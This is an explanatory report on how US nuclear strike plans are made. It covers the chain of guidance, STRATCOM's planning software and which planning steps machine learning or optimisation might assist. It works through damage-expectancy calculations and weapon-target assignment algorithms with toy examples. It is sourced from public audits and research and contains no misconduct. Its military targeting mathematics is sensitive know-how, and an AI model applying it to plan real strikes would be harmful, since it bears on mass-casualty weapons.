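# Machine learning in nuclear target planning, and the pressures bringing AI into military command

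## How a nuclear strike plan is ordered, and what machine learning does

Nuclear target planning means choosing targets for nuclear weapons, assigning weapons to them and working out how the forces would carry out each strike. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) does this planning for the United States and directs the country's nuclear forces from Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Its planners keep records on many possible targets, estimate what a weapon would do to each one, match weapons to targets and check the result. They repeat this work when the targets or weapons change.

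Some analysts and officers think this work suits machine learning, which means programming a computer by fitting a model to data instead of writing every rule by hand. The work is laborious, its data are limited and already catalogued, and speed has value. But that view conflates the technical question of which planning tasks machine learning does well with the institutional question of why armed forces want artificial intelligence (AI) in their command structures at all. A command may buy software for a task it suits badly because a rival seems to be buying it, or leave a well-suited task to people because the delay is acceptable.

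### From the president to the planners

GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet from the office that audits the federal government for Congress, is the fullest public account of how the US makes a nuclear war plan. It describes four steps. The president issues a directive on the use of nuclear weapons. The secretary of defense turns it into planning assumptions, objectives and kinds of attack. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, adds the detail that planners need. The planning staff then builds the plan. Two decades later, Pentagon officials told GAO for its *Strategic Weapons* (2012) that the process had stayed "virtually unchanged", although the last step had passed from a joint planning staff to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) and the plan's structure and targets had changed a good deal.

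Under the 1991 process, the decision to target a particular airfield serving nuclear-capable bombers came at the last of four stages. The president's directive, which Ronald Reagan had issued in November 1981, gave four broad categories of targets: nuclear forces, other military forces, political and military leadership, and the industry behind a war. The secretary's guidance, a document of 14 pages or slightly more, covered the types of target within each category, the purpose of attacking them, and constraints such as limits on collateral damage. In an annex of about 250 pages, the chairman set how many attack options the planners had to build, what each should achieve, in what circumstances a president could use it, and how much damage to a target would be enough. The planning staff then decided whether to include the airfield in the plan and which weapon to assign to it. One plan took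 about 18 months.

Political leaders set purposes and limits, and planners at the bottom of the chain make the specific choices. Those planners also do the repetitive work, so software can help them most.

Under the early policy of massive retaliation, a president facing an attack could only do nothing or launch a massive counterattack. Since the 1960s, planners have prepared a range of large and small attack options, each a package of targets and weapons that a president can order as a unit. The finished plan then goes back up for review. In 1991, the planners briefed it to the chairman, who had to approve it, and to the defense secretary's policy staff, who checked it against the guidance.

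The guidance changes with administrations. Joseph Biden reportedly issued a classified version in April 2024, as part of the fourth revision of US employment strategy since the Cold War (Mount and Kristensen, *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, 2024). It followed a formal posture review, whereas the Trump administration chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review" (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). That review will inform an update of the president's guidance, and Congress must receive a summary of the changes 60 days before they take effect (Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026). The chain itself may also change slightly. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, described a "relook" at the guidance concerning the STRATCOM commander's responsibilities and the secretary's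 authorities (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). Officials also expect the review to recommend additional limited options, which would give STRATCOM more plans to build and keep current.

### A thin record, mostly American

This account is uncertain because GAO's auditors did not see the key guidance documents or the war plan in either 1991 or 2012. They worked from briefings, interviews and papers that officials prepared for them. In 1991 they wrote that this limited their ability to verify that the process worked as officials described it.

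Outsiders have seen even less. When a new war plan took effect in July 2012, STRATCOM released only its front page under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Nuclear War Plan Updated Amidst Nuclear Policy Review*. Even the date of the chairman's current guidance is unclear. The federation dated it to June 2011, while Joint Staff officials had told GAO that the last issue was from 2004. In 2019 the Joint Chiefs published their doctrine on nuclear operations and then took it offline. The federation's *DoD Doctrine on Nuclear Operations Published, Taken Offline* documents this using a saved copy.

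Even less is publicly known about how planners work in other nuclear-armed states. American planners themselves have not always known much about an ally's plans. In 1991, for example, they compared their plan with NATO's to remove overlaps, but did not compare it with France's. The following describes American practice unless another country is named.

### Planning in peacetime and planning in a crisis

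Deliberate planning means preparing strike plans over months in peacetime, based on written guidance. Adaptive planning means making or changing strike options during a crisis or war, when planners have just learned of a target or a known target has moved.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the later edition of that doctrine, gives reasons for doing most of the planning before a crisis. Early planning lets officials and planners discuss a plan before they need it. It also exposes gaps in intelligence, leaves time to estimate intended and unintended effects, and makes a fast response possible. Prepared plans also help with adaptive planning, in which planners in a crisis may fit a strike on a new target into an existing plan, modify a plan written for a similar situation, or start afresh.

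None of these is a small job, because STRATCOM plans in unusual detail. It works out each individual sortie, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Planning Considerations* (2020), while most military headquarters leave the details to subordinate commands. To add a late target, planners must therefore find an available weapon and set the timing so that one detonation does not spoil the effect of another, a problem they call fratricide. In 1991 Pentagon officials held significant changes over to the next annual plan because they feared that inserting them would make the current one "unworkable".

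People also have a better chance of catching a mistake in preplanned targeting than in adaptive planning. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, rates AI in preplanned target selection as less risky than AI in real-time selection because people have time to examine what the software proposes, which is one of several tests he gives (Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). But speed matters most in adaptive planning, where people have the least time to check.

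### Where planning sits in nuclear command

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, planning included. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the apparatus for exercising it: people, facilities, procedures and equipment, from early-warning satellites to aircraft that can relay the president's orders if command posts on the ground are gone. Writers often run the two together. A retired US Air Force lieutenant general, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, treats NC2 as the ways and NC3 as the means, and gives NC2 five functions:

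- **Force management:** assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the nuclear forces.
- **Planning:** developing plans for the use of nuclear weapons and modifying them.
- **Situation monitoring:** gathering, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and events in the world.
- **Decision-making:** assessment, review and consultation on whether to use nuclear weapons.
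- **Force direction:** putting decisions into effect, including decisions to stop an operation or disable a weapon.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists the same five functions under NC3. This placement matters little, because people perform the functions with the equipment and procedures of NC3, under the authority of NC2.

Target planning falls under the planning function, not decision-making, which includes the authority to launch. In the United States, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Only the President can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". A program that proposes where to aim a weapon has no part in that authorisation, and Lin calls the familiar image of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a misleading caricature.

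Still, the functions depend on one another. Situation monitoring supplies information about targets, planners use it to prepare options, and a president who may have only minutes chooses among them. A mistake in a plan can therefore reach the president as one of the choices. Governments' promises to keep a human in the loop clearly cover the launch decision, but it is unsettled whether they also cover targeting recommendations.

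### Four kinds of software that people call AI

Two publications from September 2025 appear to disagree on whether AI has a place in nuclear command. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from a US think tank, described automation and AI as integral to nuclear systems for decades. They differ partly because they draw the boundary of NC3 in different places, but much of the disagreement comes from what they mean by AI. Mishra and Reiner include missile-warning software that follows fixed rules, whereas Shanahan is worried about newer systems such as language models and autonomous agents. At least four kinds of software are called AI, and they fail in different ways.

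The oldest is a set of hand-written rules. A programmer writes down what the computer should do in each case, and the same input always gives the same output. The planners of 1991 followed a principle they called attack option purity, which required all the targets of one bomber or missile to belong to the same attack option. This was presumably so that ordering one option would not use up a weapon that another needed. A few lines of code could check a whole plan for breaches. If the check let a bad plan through, someone could read the code and find the fault. Expert systems are a more elaborate version that applies many such rules drawn from specialists. Mishra and Reiner class them as deterministic but elsewhere describe them as improving with experience, which suggests that the terms are used loosely.

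Optimisation means searching for the best solution to a fully specified problem. GAO described a computer model that the 1991 planners used to place aimpoints, the locations at which they would aim weapons. It looked for places where the weapon with the lowest yield, or explosive power, could do the required damage. In simplified form, the task is to choose a location *x* and a yield *y* so as to

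minimise *y*, subject to *P*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) ≥ *d*ᵢ for every target *i* that the weapon must cover.

Here *P*ᵢ is the probability of doing the required damage to target *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the lowest probability that the planners will accept. People have to supply the formula for *P*ᵢ. The computer can then solve the problem without machine learning or examples of past strikes, and for many problems of this sort it can prove that no better answer exists. Finding the best flight path for a cruise missile, which Lin lists among the possible uses of AI in planning, can take the same form and also need not involve learning.

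Machine learning comes into its own where nobody can write the formula. No programmer can list rules that tell a mobile missile launcher from a fuel truck in every satellite photograph, at every angle and in every light. Analysts can, however, label examples. Suppose they mark 10,000 images as "launcher" or "no launcher". During **training**, the computer runs each image *x*ᵢ through a model *f*, compares the output with the analysts' label *y*ᵢ, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters *θ*, to bring down the total error:

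choose *θ* to minimise the sum over all examples of error(*f*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*), *y*ᵢ).

After training, the parameters stay fixed and the model is applied to new data, which is called **inference**. For example, an analyst gives the model a new photograph of a known missile base, the model returns a score of 0.9 for "launcher", and the analyst decides whether to change the target record. A model that predicts a quantity works the same way but returns a number instead of a label. One example is software that estimates when a missile part will fail, though it is used for force management, not planning.

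Training is itself an optimisation, which is one reason people confuse it with the optimisation used in planning. A planning optimiser uses a given formula to find a plan, while training uses examples to find the formula. That formula is statistical, and Lin draws several consequences from this. The model picks up correlations, not causes. What it learns is stored in a large number of parameters that people generally cannot read as rules, so nobody can trace a wrong answer to a faulty line of code. And users can recognise bad output only if they have some ground truth to test it against. For the launcher, that might be a sharper photograph taken the next day.

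A large language model is also a form of machine learning. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it produces a summary, an answer or code by making that prediction repeatedly. A planner might give it the chairman's old and new guidance and ask which attack options need rework. It could also draft a course of action for a commander, but that would be harder to check. Planners can test whether an aimpoint meets the damage requirement with their own formula, whereas a recommended course of action rests on judgements about what an enemy wants and will do next. For this reason, Lin considers AI better suited to optimisation. Shanahan worries that text a language model produced for a non-nuclear purpose can enter nuclear planning unlabelled, and he wants explicit disclosure wherever such tools have contributed to nuclear options.

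A working system can combine all four. A language model might read a planner's request, call an optimiser to place the aimpoints, draw on target records that an image classifier helped to update, and pass the result to a rule-checker. An outsider therefore learns little from hearing that a command uses AI. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but in the passage that Mishra and Reiner quote he did not specify which planning tasks he meant. According to Lin, it was not publicly known as of 2025 how any country used AI for any specific NC2 purpose.

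## The steps and the labour of nuclear target planning

The most detailed public evidence on nuclear planners' daily work concerns their software. In a secret requirements document, U.S. Strategic Command (1994) set out what it wanted from a modernised Strategic War Planning System. Its staff used this collection of programs to build the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US nuclear war plan of the time. Before the document's release, censors removed most of the numbers, including the days allowed for each step, as well as the lists of what each step had to produce. The document dates from December 1994 and the computers it describes are long gone, but it still shows the order of the work, how many people did it and what could send them back to an earlier step.

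In 1991 GAO divided the work into three phases: targeting, application (turning assignments into missions) and analysis. The phases overlapped, but STRATCOM called the effort "basically a sequential process" in which planners had to finish, or nearly finish, one step before starting the next. A wrong entry near the beginning can therefore spoil the work at every later step.

### Target records and the choice of targets

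Target planning starts with a record of every place a planner might want to strike. In 1991 the Defense Intelligence Agency kept these records in a database called the Target Data Inventory. For an airfield that serves nuclear-capable bombers, planners would need at least its location, size and hardness (an estimate of how well its structures would withstand a nuclear explosion). The planning staff searched the inventory for installations that fitted its guidance and called the resulting list the National Target Base.

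Analysts have to revise a record when something on the ground changes, such as a new runway, or when they learn more about the target. GAO reported that the estimated hardness of some Soviet targets had changed several times, and that only one of those changes followed Soviet work to strengthen a target. The others came from tests of nuclear effects, computer models and new intelligence. If analysts find that the airfield's command bunker is harder than they had thought, the weapon assigned to it may be too weak, and planners would then have to move the aimpoint or find another weapon.

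Choosing targets involves discarding most of the candidates. In *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President John F. Kennedy on the first such plan, the Joint Chiefs of Staff explained that planners had started with more than 80,000 potential targets in a catalogue called the Bombing Encyclopedia and cut them to 3,729 installations that they considered essential to attack. Until then, commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific had planned their own nuclear strikes alongside Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command that ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and often more than one of them wanted the same target. A single list removed the duplicates, which conferences between the commanders had failed to do.

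The number of targets later grew and then shrank. Kristensen (2001), in *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies May 2001*, put it at about 16,000 in the mid-1980s and 7,000 in 1991, and cited unofficial estimates of 2,500 to 3,000 for 2001. Published figures for 1991 differ, and the counts may not all define a target in the same way, but the decline is clear enough, and policy explains much of it. The fall to 7,000 followed several years of review inside the Pentagon. The United States removed China from the plan in 1982, when it saw China as a potential partner against the Soviet Union, and restored it in 1998 after a new presidential directive. Restoring a country to the plan requires planners to choose targets, set aimpoints and assign weapons for the whole country, even if no installation there has changed.

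### Aimpoints and weapons

Planners next group installations that lie close together and set an aimpoint, or "desired ground zero", for each group. The 3,729 installations in SIOP-62 needed only 1,060 aimpoints. In 1991, planners setting an aimpoint with their computer model needed the location and hardness of each installation, the damage their guidance required, and the yield, accuracy and height of burst of the weapons on hand.

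Limits on collateral damage can override the result. Pentagon officials told GAO that planners might leave a strategically important installation out of an attack option for this reason. Because installations share aimpoints, a change to one affects its neighbours. If planners remove an airfield from the option, the best aimpoint for a fuel depot beside it may move, and a smaller weapon may be enough.

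The planners then assign weapons to the aimpoints. They compare each weapon's range, yield, accuracy and speed of delivery with each target's location and vulnerability, and with any instruction in the guidance about how soon to hit it. The military commanders who own the weapons supply estimates of the weapons' reliability and chance of surviving until launch. The resulting list pairs every aimpoint with at least one weapon, and often several. For SIOP-62, the planners kept adding weapons to an aimpoint until they reached the required assurance of delivery. The fully prepared force carried 3,267 weapons, about three for each aimpoint. Thirty years later, according to Kristensen, Strategic Air Command's rule of thumb was 20 warheads for every eight aimpoints, to allow for malfunctions, losses and enemy defences.

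Changes in a country's own forces disturb this step at least as much as changes in the enemy's. When the Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy, practically every command was due to gain or lose weapon systems within 12 months, so the planners gave a target to every system that would be ready at any time in the plan's life. In 1990 the Air Force took its Short-Range Attack Missile off alert bombers because of doubts about the safety of its ageing warheads. Any target that depended on one of those missiles would have needed another weapon. In 1994 STRATCOM wanted software that could work such losses into the existing plan and calculate how much they weakened it.

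By then a program called Automated SIOP Allocation made the assignments and planners reviewed them. The review mattered because the program had no exact definition of a good plan. STRATCOM listed quality factors, some from the chairman's guidance and others from local manuals and the planners' own experience, but wrote, "No attempt is made to define an overall quality objective function." An objective function is the single score that an optimisation program tries to raise or lower. Planners judged how much weight to give each factor, which depended on the forces available, the guidance and whether the country was at peace or in a crisis.

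### Missions and timing

An assignment records which weapon should hit which aimpoint, and a mission plan contains the instructions for getting it there. For a ballistic missile, planners have to respect limits on the warhead's re-entry angle and the height at which it explodes. If one missile carries several warheads, it must be able to reach all their aimpoints in a single flight.

Aircraft take more planning than missiles because they have crews, burn fuel and must get past defences. U.S. Strategic Command named range, weight, flight profile and the angle of bank in a turn among the limits on a bomber's plan. The tanker aircraft that meet the bomber on the way need their own plans. The censored lists of products give a rough idea of the difference. In the document's table of contents, the products for aircraft missions run to four pages, those for missile missions to two, and those for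 targeting to one.

Operators of the B-2, a stealth bomber then new to service, told GAO in the 1990s that a nuclear strike took 192 hours to plan, or eight days around the clock. This figure covers one aircraft type in one decade, so it doesn't show how long an average mission takes to plan. A missile strike would probably take much less time because there is no crew to bring home.

Defences also make some missions depend on the success of earlier ones. In SIOP-62, the first weapons were to hit defences at the edge of enemy territory so that later aircraft could pass through the gap and bomb targets further in. The chiefs called this "bomb as you go". Where Soviet defences were too extensive for this, planners routed aircraft as low as possible.

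Once the missions exist, planners set their times to prevent fratricide between weapons and to keep explosions away from friendly aircraft on their way to other targets. They check the list of sorties for conflicts and remove them by changing a launch time or an aircraft's speed. The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of weapons, because *n* detonations give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. One detonation at each of SIOP-62's 1,060 aimpoints would give 561,270 pairs. A computer can dismiss most of these at once because the detonations are hundreds of miles apart, but somebody has to resolve the rest, and each change may create a new conflict.

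Nobody knew how much warning there would be, so SIOP-62's planners prepared 14 options based on the time available to ready weapons. With almost no warning, 1,004 aircraft and missiles could leave at once. After six hours there would be 1,658, and with 14 hours or more there would be 2,244. Each force needed its own timing. The plan worked only as a whole, and the chiefs warned Kennedy that there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan" once he had given the order. A president could still withhold strikes on a category of targets, such as cities, but the chiefs said that this would involve "grave risks" because the remaining attacks relied on the withheld ones.

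### Consequences, checks and delivery

Analysts then estimate what the plan would achieve. In 1991 they used what GAO called a consequences of execution model, which combined the missions with data on weapons and targets to calculate a damage expectancy for each attack option. The model left out strikes on mobile targets. The guidance set a damage level for individual targets but not for an option as a whole, so officers and policy staff had to decide whether a low figure for an option was acceptable. STRATCOM wanted to run this analysis while planners were still building the plan, so that they could see how well it met its objectives.

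Recent evidence exists for only a few steps, including this one. The National Strategic Research Institute at the University of Nebraska (NSRI 2023) announced a $4 million contract to support STRATCOM's planning software, including a feature called Enhanced Consequence Analysis. The institute's specialists explained how different nuclear effects occur and how they bear on planning, and drew prototype layouts of the workflow. So STRATCOM was still paying people to work out how to build knowledge of weapons effects into the software.

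People and machines both check the plan. STRATCOM's 1994 figures list nine planners for quality review. At the end of the application phase, the planning staff also briefed the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's policy office on the targets and aimpoints, early enough to deal with objections before the plan was complete. The last technical check takes place at the weapon. The fire control system of a missile or aircraft can reject the planning data it receives as infeasible, which STRATCOM called a field abort. The planners then have to find the error and send new data. STRATCOM set a maximum rate for such rejections at missile units, but the censors removed the figure.

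Distribution involves giving each force the data it needs. Missile crews need instructions for targeting and launch times, and bomber crews need routes. Data for submarine missiles went through a naval laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, whose software had to accept STRATCOM's output. Some of these exchanges were not yet electronic in 1994. For many links, STRATCOM required only a way to move the data, such as carrying a tape from one computer to another, and described a direct connection as desirable. The units also had to do some planning themselves before they could load anything into a weapon.

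### How many people and how much time

STRATCOM expected about 30 planners to use the system for targeting, nine for quality review, and apparently 50 each for weapons assignment and analysis. The weapons assignment group presumably included mission planners, who are not listed separately. Of these roughly 140 people, about 55 would be using the system at the busiest times and 30 on average.

If the whole planning staff had spent the full 18 months on one plan, it would have taken about 210 person-years. The real figure for headquarters was lower, because the same staff also kept the current plan up to date. A new plan took effect every 1 October, so with an 18-month cycle, work on each plan began about six months before the previous one came into force. But the estimate leaves out the intelligence analysts who maintained target records, the planners at bomber and missile units, and the people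 who kept the software running. The planning staff was small by military standards, and its plans took a long time mainly because so many steps could not start until others were finished.

STRATCOM drew up a time budget for deliberate planning, counted in working days, and marked its critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines the earliest finishing date. Shortening a step on that path brings the date forward until another chain becomes the longest. Shortening any other step saves labour but does not change the date. The figures are censored, so outsiders cannot calculate which step delayed the plan most.

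Planning times also depend on when the measurement starts and stops. For deliberate planning, STRATCOM counted from the arrival of the chairman's final guidance until units could load the data into their weapons. For adaptive planning, it stopped counting when headquarters had completed the plan, before approval, distribution and unit-level planning. Neither measure included changes to databases or software that the planners might need first. A claim that a command can produce a new option in a certain number of hours may therefore leave out much of the wait before anyone could carry out the option.

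The command's own remedy was to stop redoing work that had not changed. It had noticed that many pairings of weapons and targets stayed much the same from one plan to the next, and it proposed to carry over these pairings, which it called a **stable nucleus**. Under a new process called the Living SIOP, routine changes to targets would be handled as maintenance, larger changes in the forces would lead to a revision, and only major new guidance would require the full process. STRATCOM and the Joint Staff would negotiate which route a change should take. The idea needed no advance in computing, though STRATCOM thought the full savings would depend on better software.

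### Automation before machine learning

Strategic Air Command's planners had used computers since the 1960s, when the Strategic War Planning System began. Over the next decades programmers altered the system whenever forces or guidance changed, and by 1994 it had grown to about 20 million lines of code. Its main applications depended on an IBM mainframe, and its data was stored in 24 databases, some of which held the same information. More than 17 applications needed maps or other geographic data, in various formats.

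Planners already had programs for setting aimpoints, assigning weapons, routing aircraft, planning missile flights, resolving timing conflicts and estimating damage. People prepared the inputs for these programs, reviewed the results and passed them on. The software also created work, since new instructions from the president could require a programmer to rewrite code before planning could start. STRATCOM asked that new tools, where practicable, use rules that planners could change themselves instead of "hard-coded guidance".

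The Federation of American Scientists recorded that the modernisation cut development time from 18 months to 15, with a goal of six once the new system was fully operational. The program merged the 24 databases into one and cut the number of data types in it tenfold. It also aimed to reduce the staff by 26 per cent, which would save more than $13 million a year. In July 1997 Air Force testers tried the new missile-planning software on a real planning cycle, and it met its targets throughout. Its users thought it much better than the old system, but they found weaknesses in document production, error handling and software complexity.

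Most of this came from replacing many databases with one, replacing a mainframe with workstations, reducing repetition and simplifying procedures. A proposal to speed up planning with machine learning should therefore show that it would do better than further changes of this kind.

In the 2000s the system became the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN). The U.S. Air Force, which manages the budget, linked ISPAN's wider role to STRATCOM's new missions after 2002, including missile defence, space and information operations. ISPAN consisted of 15 to 17 linked applications, depending on the account. Planners use its central component, the Mission Planning and Analysis System, to develop nuclear and conventional attack options. The Air Force modernised it in numbered increments. Increment 4 was meant to shorten crisis planning, according to the U.S. Air Force budget request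 for 2020. The U.S. Air Force's *Integrated Strategic Planning & Analysis Network* put the cost of Increment 5 at $156.5 million between 2018 and 2024.

A successor now under development brings together six programs, covering attack planning, joint work between commands, decision support for national leaders, planning at mobile command posts, and the readiness and survivability of the nuclear forces. In June 2025 the Air Force asked Congress for $75.2 million to develop it in the 2026 fiscal year, up from $62.8 million two years earlier, according to *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, a summary by HigherGov, a company that compiles federal budget data. The summary lists another $6.4 million for equipment and other purchases.

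The planned work for 2025 and 2026 includes support for more types of weapon, stronger cyber security and automatic delivery of software updates. Machine learning does not appear in either summary. This is weak evidence that the work excludes it, since budget request summaries can omit a great deal and the work is highly classified. It does suggest that much of the money goes on joining old programs together. New suppliers may get an opening, because the Air Force plans to reopen some of the software contracts to competition over three years (Defense Daily's *USAF May Recompete Software Applications for STRATCOM System*).

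### Repetition, judgement and policy

Judging by GAO's and STRATCOM's descriptions, almost every step involves some repetitive work, some expert judgement and some policy, though neither organisation sorted the steps by the kind of thinking they need.

| Step | Repetitive work | Expert judgement | Policy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping target records | Updating entries and removing duplicates | Estimating hardness and what an installation is for | Which countries to plan against |
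| Selecting targets | Comparing thousands of records with the guidance | Deciding whether an unusual installation fits a category | Categories of target and limits on collateral damage |
| Setting aimpoints | Testing positions, yields and heights of burst | Deciding whether the model suits an unusual site | How much damage is enough |
| Assigning weapons | Matching weapons to aimpoints and checking the rules | Weighing one quality factor against another | How many options to prepare and whether to hold a reserve |
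| Planning missions | Calculating trajectories, routes and fuel | Choosing tactics against defences | Limits that protect allies and friendly forces |
| Setting times | Comparing detonations and adjusting launches | Choosing which strike to move | How soon to hit certain targets |
| Analysing consequences | Running the damage model for each option | Judging whether its assumptions hold | Whether the expected result is acceptable |
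| Checking and distributing | Testing data against weapon limits and sending them out | Tracing the cause of a rejected mission | Approving the plan |

Computers took over much of the repetitive calculation decades ago. Machine learning is more likely to help with target records, which analysts update by checking photographs and reports for changes.

Tasks can also move between the columns without anyone deciding to move them. Suppose a programmer wants the computer to assign weapons with less human review. The program needs one score for each possible plan, so the programmer must decide how much extra collateral damage is worth a slightly better chance of destroying the airfield. In 1994 a planner made such trade-offs case by case, within limits set by political leaders. The software would instead apply one fixed number to every target in the plan, and the officials who review the plan may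 never see that number.

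## Damage estimates and the matching of weapons to targets

Any score for a whole plan starts from a smaller number: the probability that one assigned weapon arrives and does the required damage. Planners call it **damage expectancy**. They calculate it as a product, because the weapon has to pass several stages and a failure at any one of them saves the target. It must survive until launch, work as designed, get past the defences and then do the damage. With invented probabilities for these four stages, the damage expectancy is

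0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.69.

None of the four looks bad, yet the weapon fails almost one time in three.

The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) makes the same calculation with two factors, the probability of arrival and the probability of damage. In the example, the probability of arrival is 0.81, the product of the first three stages. Analysts estimate it from intelligence about the enemy's defences and from the weapon's likely route, so changing the route can change the estimate. The guide also warns planners against counting reliability twice, because the standard method for estimating damage from conventional weapons already includes it.

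### Weapons that fail together

If a damage expectancy of 0.69 is too low, planners can assign a second weapon. If the two weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.31 × 0.31, or about 0.10, so adding the second raises the damage expectancy to about 0.90. For *n* such weapons, it is 1 − (1 − 0.69)ⁿ.

According to the guide, a common mistake is to combine the two damage probabilities first and then multiply by the probability of arrival, which in the example gives 0.79 instead of 0.90. The lower figure is wrong if the weapons arrive or fail independently, but it would be right if they always arrived or failed together. Weapons might sometimes fail together, because one attack could destroy two missiles at the same base, or two weapons of the same design could share a fault.

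An error about the target can do more harm, because it affects every weapon aimed there. Suppose the 0.85 in the example reflects a 15 per cent chance that a bunker is too hard for any weapon of this type. A second weapon then raises the damage expectancy from 0.69 to 0.82, and further weapons cannot raise it above 0.85. A planner who assumed that the weapons succeed or fail independently would expect three of them to give 0.97.

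The independence assumption is easy to overlook because it is implicit in multiplying the probabilities. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) states it explicitly, defining its product as the chance of missing a target with "simultaneous independent use" of several weapons. Software that uses the same product without checking for shared causes of failure will report too much confidence.

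### The assignment problem

Planners rarely have enough weapons to give every target all they would like. **Weapon-target assignment** is the mathematical problem of matching a limited stock to the targets so as to achieve the most. In its basic form, the task is to

minimise Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ).

Here *V*ⱼ is the value someone has given to target *j*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon *i* destroys it. Each weapon can go to only one target. The product, taken over the weapons assigned to a target, is that target's chance of surviving, and the sum is the total value expected to survive. Minimising this sum also maximises the expected value destroyed, since the two add up to the value of all the targets.

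A case with two weapons and two targets is small enough to solve by hand. Target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 9. Weapon 1 has a 0.9 chance of destroying A and a 0.8 chance of destroying B. Weapon 2 has a 0.8 chance against A but only 0.2 against B.

| Assignment | Expected value destroyed | Expected value surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 to A, weapon 2 to B | 9.0 + 1.8 = 10.8 | 8.2 |
| Weapon 1 to B, weapon 2 to A | 7.2 + 8.0 = 15.2 | 3.8 |
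| Both to A | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| Both to B | 7.6 | 11.4 |

Making the best single pairing first is a natural approach, but it can lower the total because it ignores what will be left for the second weapon. Here it assigns weapon 1 to A, which destroys an expected 9. Weapon 2 then adds most against B, bringing the total to 10.8. The best assignment uses weapon 2 on A and weapon 1 on B, for a total of 15.2, about 40 per cent more. Weapon 1 is better against both targets, but weapon 2 is nearly as good against A and almost useless against B.

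### How hard the search is

If every weapon must be assigned to a target, two weapons and two targets allow 2² = 4 possible assignments, and *m* weapons and *n* targets allow *n*ᵐ. Ten of each allow 10 billion. Twenty of each allow about 10²⁶, and a computer checking a billion assignments a second would need more than three billion years to get through them.

Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete, at least in a weaker sense of the term, according to *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014). Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed assignment leaves less than a given value surviving, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such an assignment in every case. A method that did would also quickly solve a large family of other hard problems, including many in scheduling and routing.

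This applies only to the worst case. A method could still solve most practical cases quickly, or get close to the best answer. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* itself gives an efficient way to get as close as the user likes, provided the number of targets is fixed.

### Exact methods

An exact method finds the best assignment of weapons to targets and proves that no other is better. For a long time, such methods could not solve problems large enough to be useful. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported that no existing exact method could solve even a problem with 20 weapons and 20 targets.

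*Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) describes a method that handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. The method chooses a group of weapons for each target instead of assigning each weapon separately. The program can calculate in advance the target value that would survive an attack by a given group, which removes the product of survival probabilities from the optimization. The remaining problem is to choose one group for each target so that no weapon appears twice.

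With 20 weapons, each target has more than a million possible groups, so the program starts with a few and solves an easier version of the problem, in which a target may receive, say, half of one group and half of another. The solution gives each weapon a value, which reflects how much less damage the other targets would suffer without it. The program uses these values to find new groups that could improve the solution, adds them and solves again. When no such group remains, it removes any remaining fractions of groups by adding constraints and splitting the problem into separate cases. No real assignment can do better than the best solution to the easier version, so the program can stop once it finds one that does as well.

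In *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026) tested Bertsimas and Paskov's method and two related ones on a desktop computer. They wrote that the problem in its original form takes at least several tens of minutes to solve with 200 weapons and 200 targets. Bertsimas and Paskov's method took a tenth of a second. It took about half a second for 400 of each and about three minutes for 10,000 of each, in which case it created about 152,000 of an astronomically large number of possible groups. The gain came mostly from writing the problem down differently, and none of this involved machine learning.

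The problem takes longer to solve when there are more weapons than targets. With 5,000 targets, the solver took 22 seconds for 5,000 weapons and almost 20 minutes for 7,500. Past nuclear plans had even more weapons per aimpoint, though far fewer aimpoints than the largest test cases. Even if such a plan took hours to solve, that would be a tiny part of a planning cycle lasting many months.

A real plan also has constraints that the basic problem leaves out, such as limits on missile flights and detonation timing. According to Pytlak and colleagues, adding constraints to the fastest method is far more complex than adding them to a slower one that approximates the curved part of the formula with straight lines. A nuclear planning command would probably have to give up some of the speed in these benchmarks to get a plan it could carry out.

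### Rules of thumb

A heuristic gives a good answer quickly without proving that it is the best. The pairing rule that went wrong with targets A and B is a simple example. In a refined version, which researchers call maximum marginal return, the program makes the assignment at each step that adds the most to the total, given the weapons already assigned. Other heuristics start with a complete plan and try to improve it. Swapping the two weapons in the example would raise the total from 10.8 to 15.2. Genetic algorithms keep a population of plans, combine parts of the better ones and make random changes.

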